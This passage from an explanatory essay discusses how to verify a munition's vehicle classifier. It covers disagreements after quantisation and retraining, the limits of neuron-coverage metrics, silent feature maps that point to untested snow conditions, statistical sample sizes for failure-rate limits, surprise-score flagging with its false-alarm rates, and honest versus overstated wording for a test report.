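Retraining raises the same difficulty, because it can change every weight. It also does not reliably repair the effects of compression. Hu and colleagues took the inputs on which the original and quantised networks disagreed, added them to the training data, retrained the original network and quantised it again. The total number of disagreements did not fall, because new ones appeared.

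If the supplier retrains the munition's classifier on 500 photographs of lorries with tarpaulins, the army can't assume that the classifier's other behaviour is unchanged. The AMLAS guidance requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. Paterson and colleagues give an example in which quantisation lowers a road-sign detector's precision, and they rerun the verification tests on the hardware that will carry the detector.

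Rane offers a quick first check that needs no labels. The tester picks the 200 images on which the original network's top two answers have the closest scores, and runs them through the new version. If any answer differs from the original network's, that is a warning. The check flagged all 46 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of answers on the full test sets, and none of the conversions that changed no answers.

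The check shows that answers have changed, but not whether they are worse. It could also miss changes to answers the original network was sure about. Hu and colleagues found 226 such changes on small colour photographs. Choosing images by coverage would be no safer. The tool *DiverGet* (2022) searches for disagreements between a network and its quantised version, and can use k-multisection coverage as a guide, but its developers warn that different neuron outputs need not lead to different labels.

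### Low coverage and silent neurons

The army can still learn something from the 20 feature maps that never switched on in the tests. The supplier runs the training photographs through the network and finds that 14 of the 20 don't switch on for those either. These 14 are probably useless, and the army can ignore them. The other six switch on for some training photographs, nearly all of which show vehicles in snow. The test photographs are from May to September, so the tests don't cover vehicles in snow.

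Some evidence supports treating low coverage as a reason to look for missing kinds of input. In tests by Usman and colleagues, test sets containing only one digit scored lower than mixed sets on most coverage criteria. One exception was neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, the setting the munition's supplier chose, so the army would do better with a higher threshold or with k-multisection coverage. Even then, high coverage would not be a reason to stop looking for missing kinds of input.

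The evidence for interpreting individual neurons is weaker. Pei and colleagues conceded that a neuron doesn't always match a feature. The six maps might respond to bright backgrounds, in which case white sand would activate them too. The army should treat the maps as a clue and check the photographs.

Usman and colleagues also suggest deleting neurons that the tests never cover, to make the network smaller. This would be dangerous in the munition. The six snow maps output zero for every test photograph, so deleting them would not change any test result, but the classifier would lose part of what it had learned about snow.

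### Comparing two sets of photographs

Suppose the army has two sets of 5,000 unlabelled photographs and can label only one set. It can run both through the same network with the same settings. If one set reaches 70% k-multisection coverage and the other 45%, the set with lower coverage may consist largely of near-copies, such as neighbouring frames from a few videos.

The evidence for coverage is strongest when it is used to compare test sets, because Ren and colleagues found that it usually distinguishes varied texts from near-copies. But if two sets had coverage of 70% and 68%, the army should ignore the difference, because a gap that small doesn't indicate which set would reveal more mistakes. The army also can't learn anything from the comparison about conditions that both sets lack.

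Usman and colleagues propose replacing a large test set with a smaller one that has the same coverage. Suppose the first 900 of the supplier's photographs already reach 98% coverage. Even if all 900 showed civilian vehicles, independently photographed, and the classifier got every one right, the army could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.33%, and its limit is 0.1%. With 12,000 such photographs, the same calculation gives 0.025%. Dropping photographs that add no coverage would therefore remove evidence the army needs to show that the classifier meets the limit.

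### Flagging unfamiliar vehicles

Neuron outputs can also help identify inputs unlike the training data, in testing and in flight. The munition could calculate a surprise score for each vehicle and refer the unusual ones to its operator. The AMLAS guidance recommends checking that inputs stay close to the training data, and requires the system to monitor the network's internal states as well as its outputs.

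Kim, Feldt and Yoo's detectors picked out artificially altered images well, but surprise coverage hardly tracked ordinary mistakes in the experiments by Chen, Yan and colleagues. The tarpaulined lorry may produce activations very similar to those from the training images, in which case it would not be flagged.

False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones. Suppose 1% of vehicles are unfamiliar, and the score flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 vehicles, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 990 familiar ones, so about 8% of the flags are correct. An operator who sees so many false alarms may start to dismiss the flags. The supplier would also have to calculate the scores with the compressed network, because rounding changes the neuron outputs used in the scores.

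### Two sentences for the test report

After measuring the munition's own network, the army could honestly write:

> The test used 20,000 photographs, 8,000 of them altered to raise coverage. In the 8-bit network installed in the munition (file hash attached), 940 of the 1,000 feature maps in the convolutional layers gave a value above 0 for at least one of these photographs. Six of the other 60 maps respond to training photographs of snow, but none of the test photographs show snow.

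It could not honestly write:

> The classifier achieved 98% neuron coverage, which shows that testing was thorough and that no important failures remain.

Anyone with the file and the photographs can check the honest version, which also gives the army a reason to photograph vehicles in snow. No coverage figure could support the claim that the classifier meets the limit of one in 1,000. To show that, the supplier would need to count the classifier's mistakes on independent photographs of civilian vehicles, including lorries with tarpaulins, taken in every season and run through the network that will be used in the weapon.
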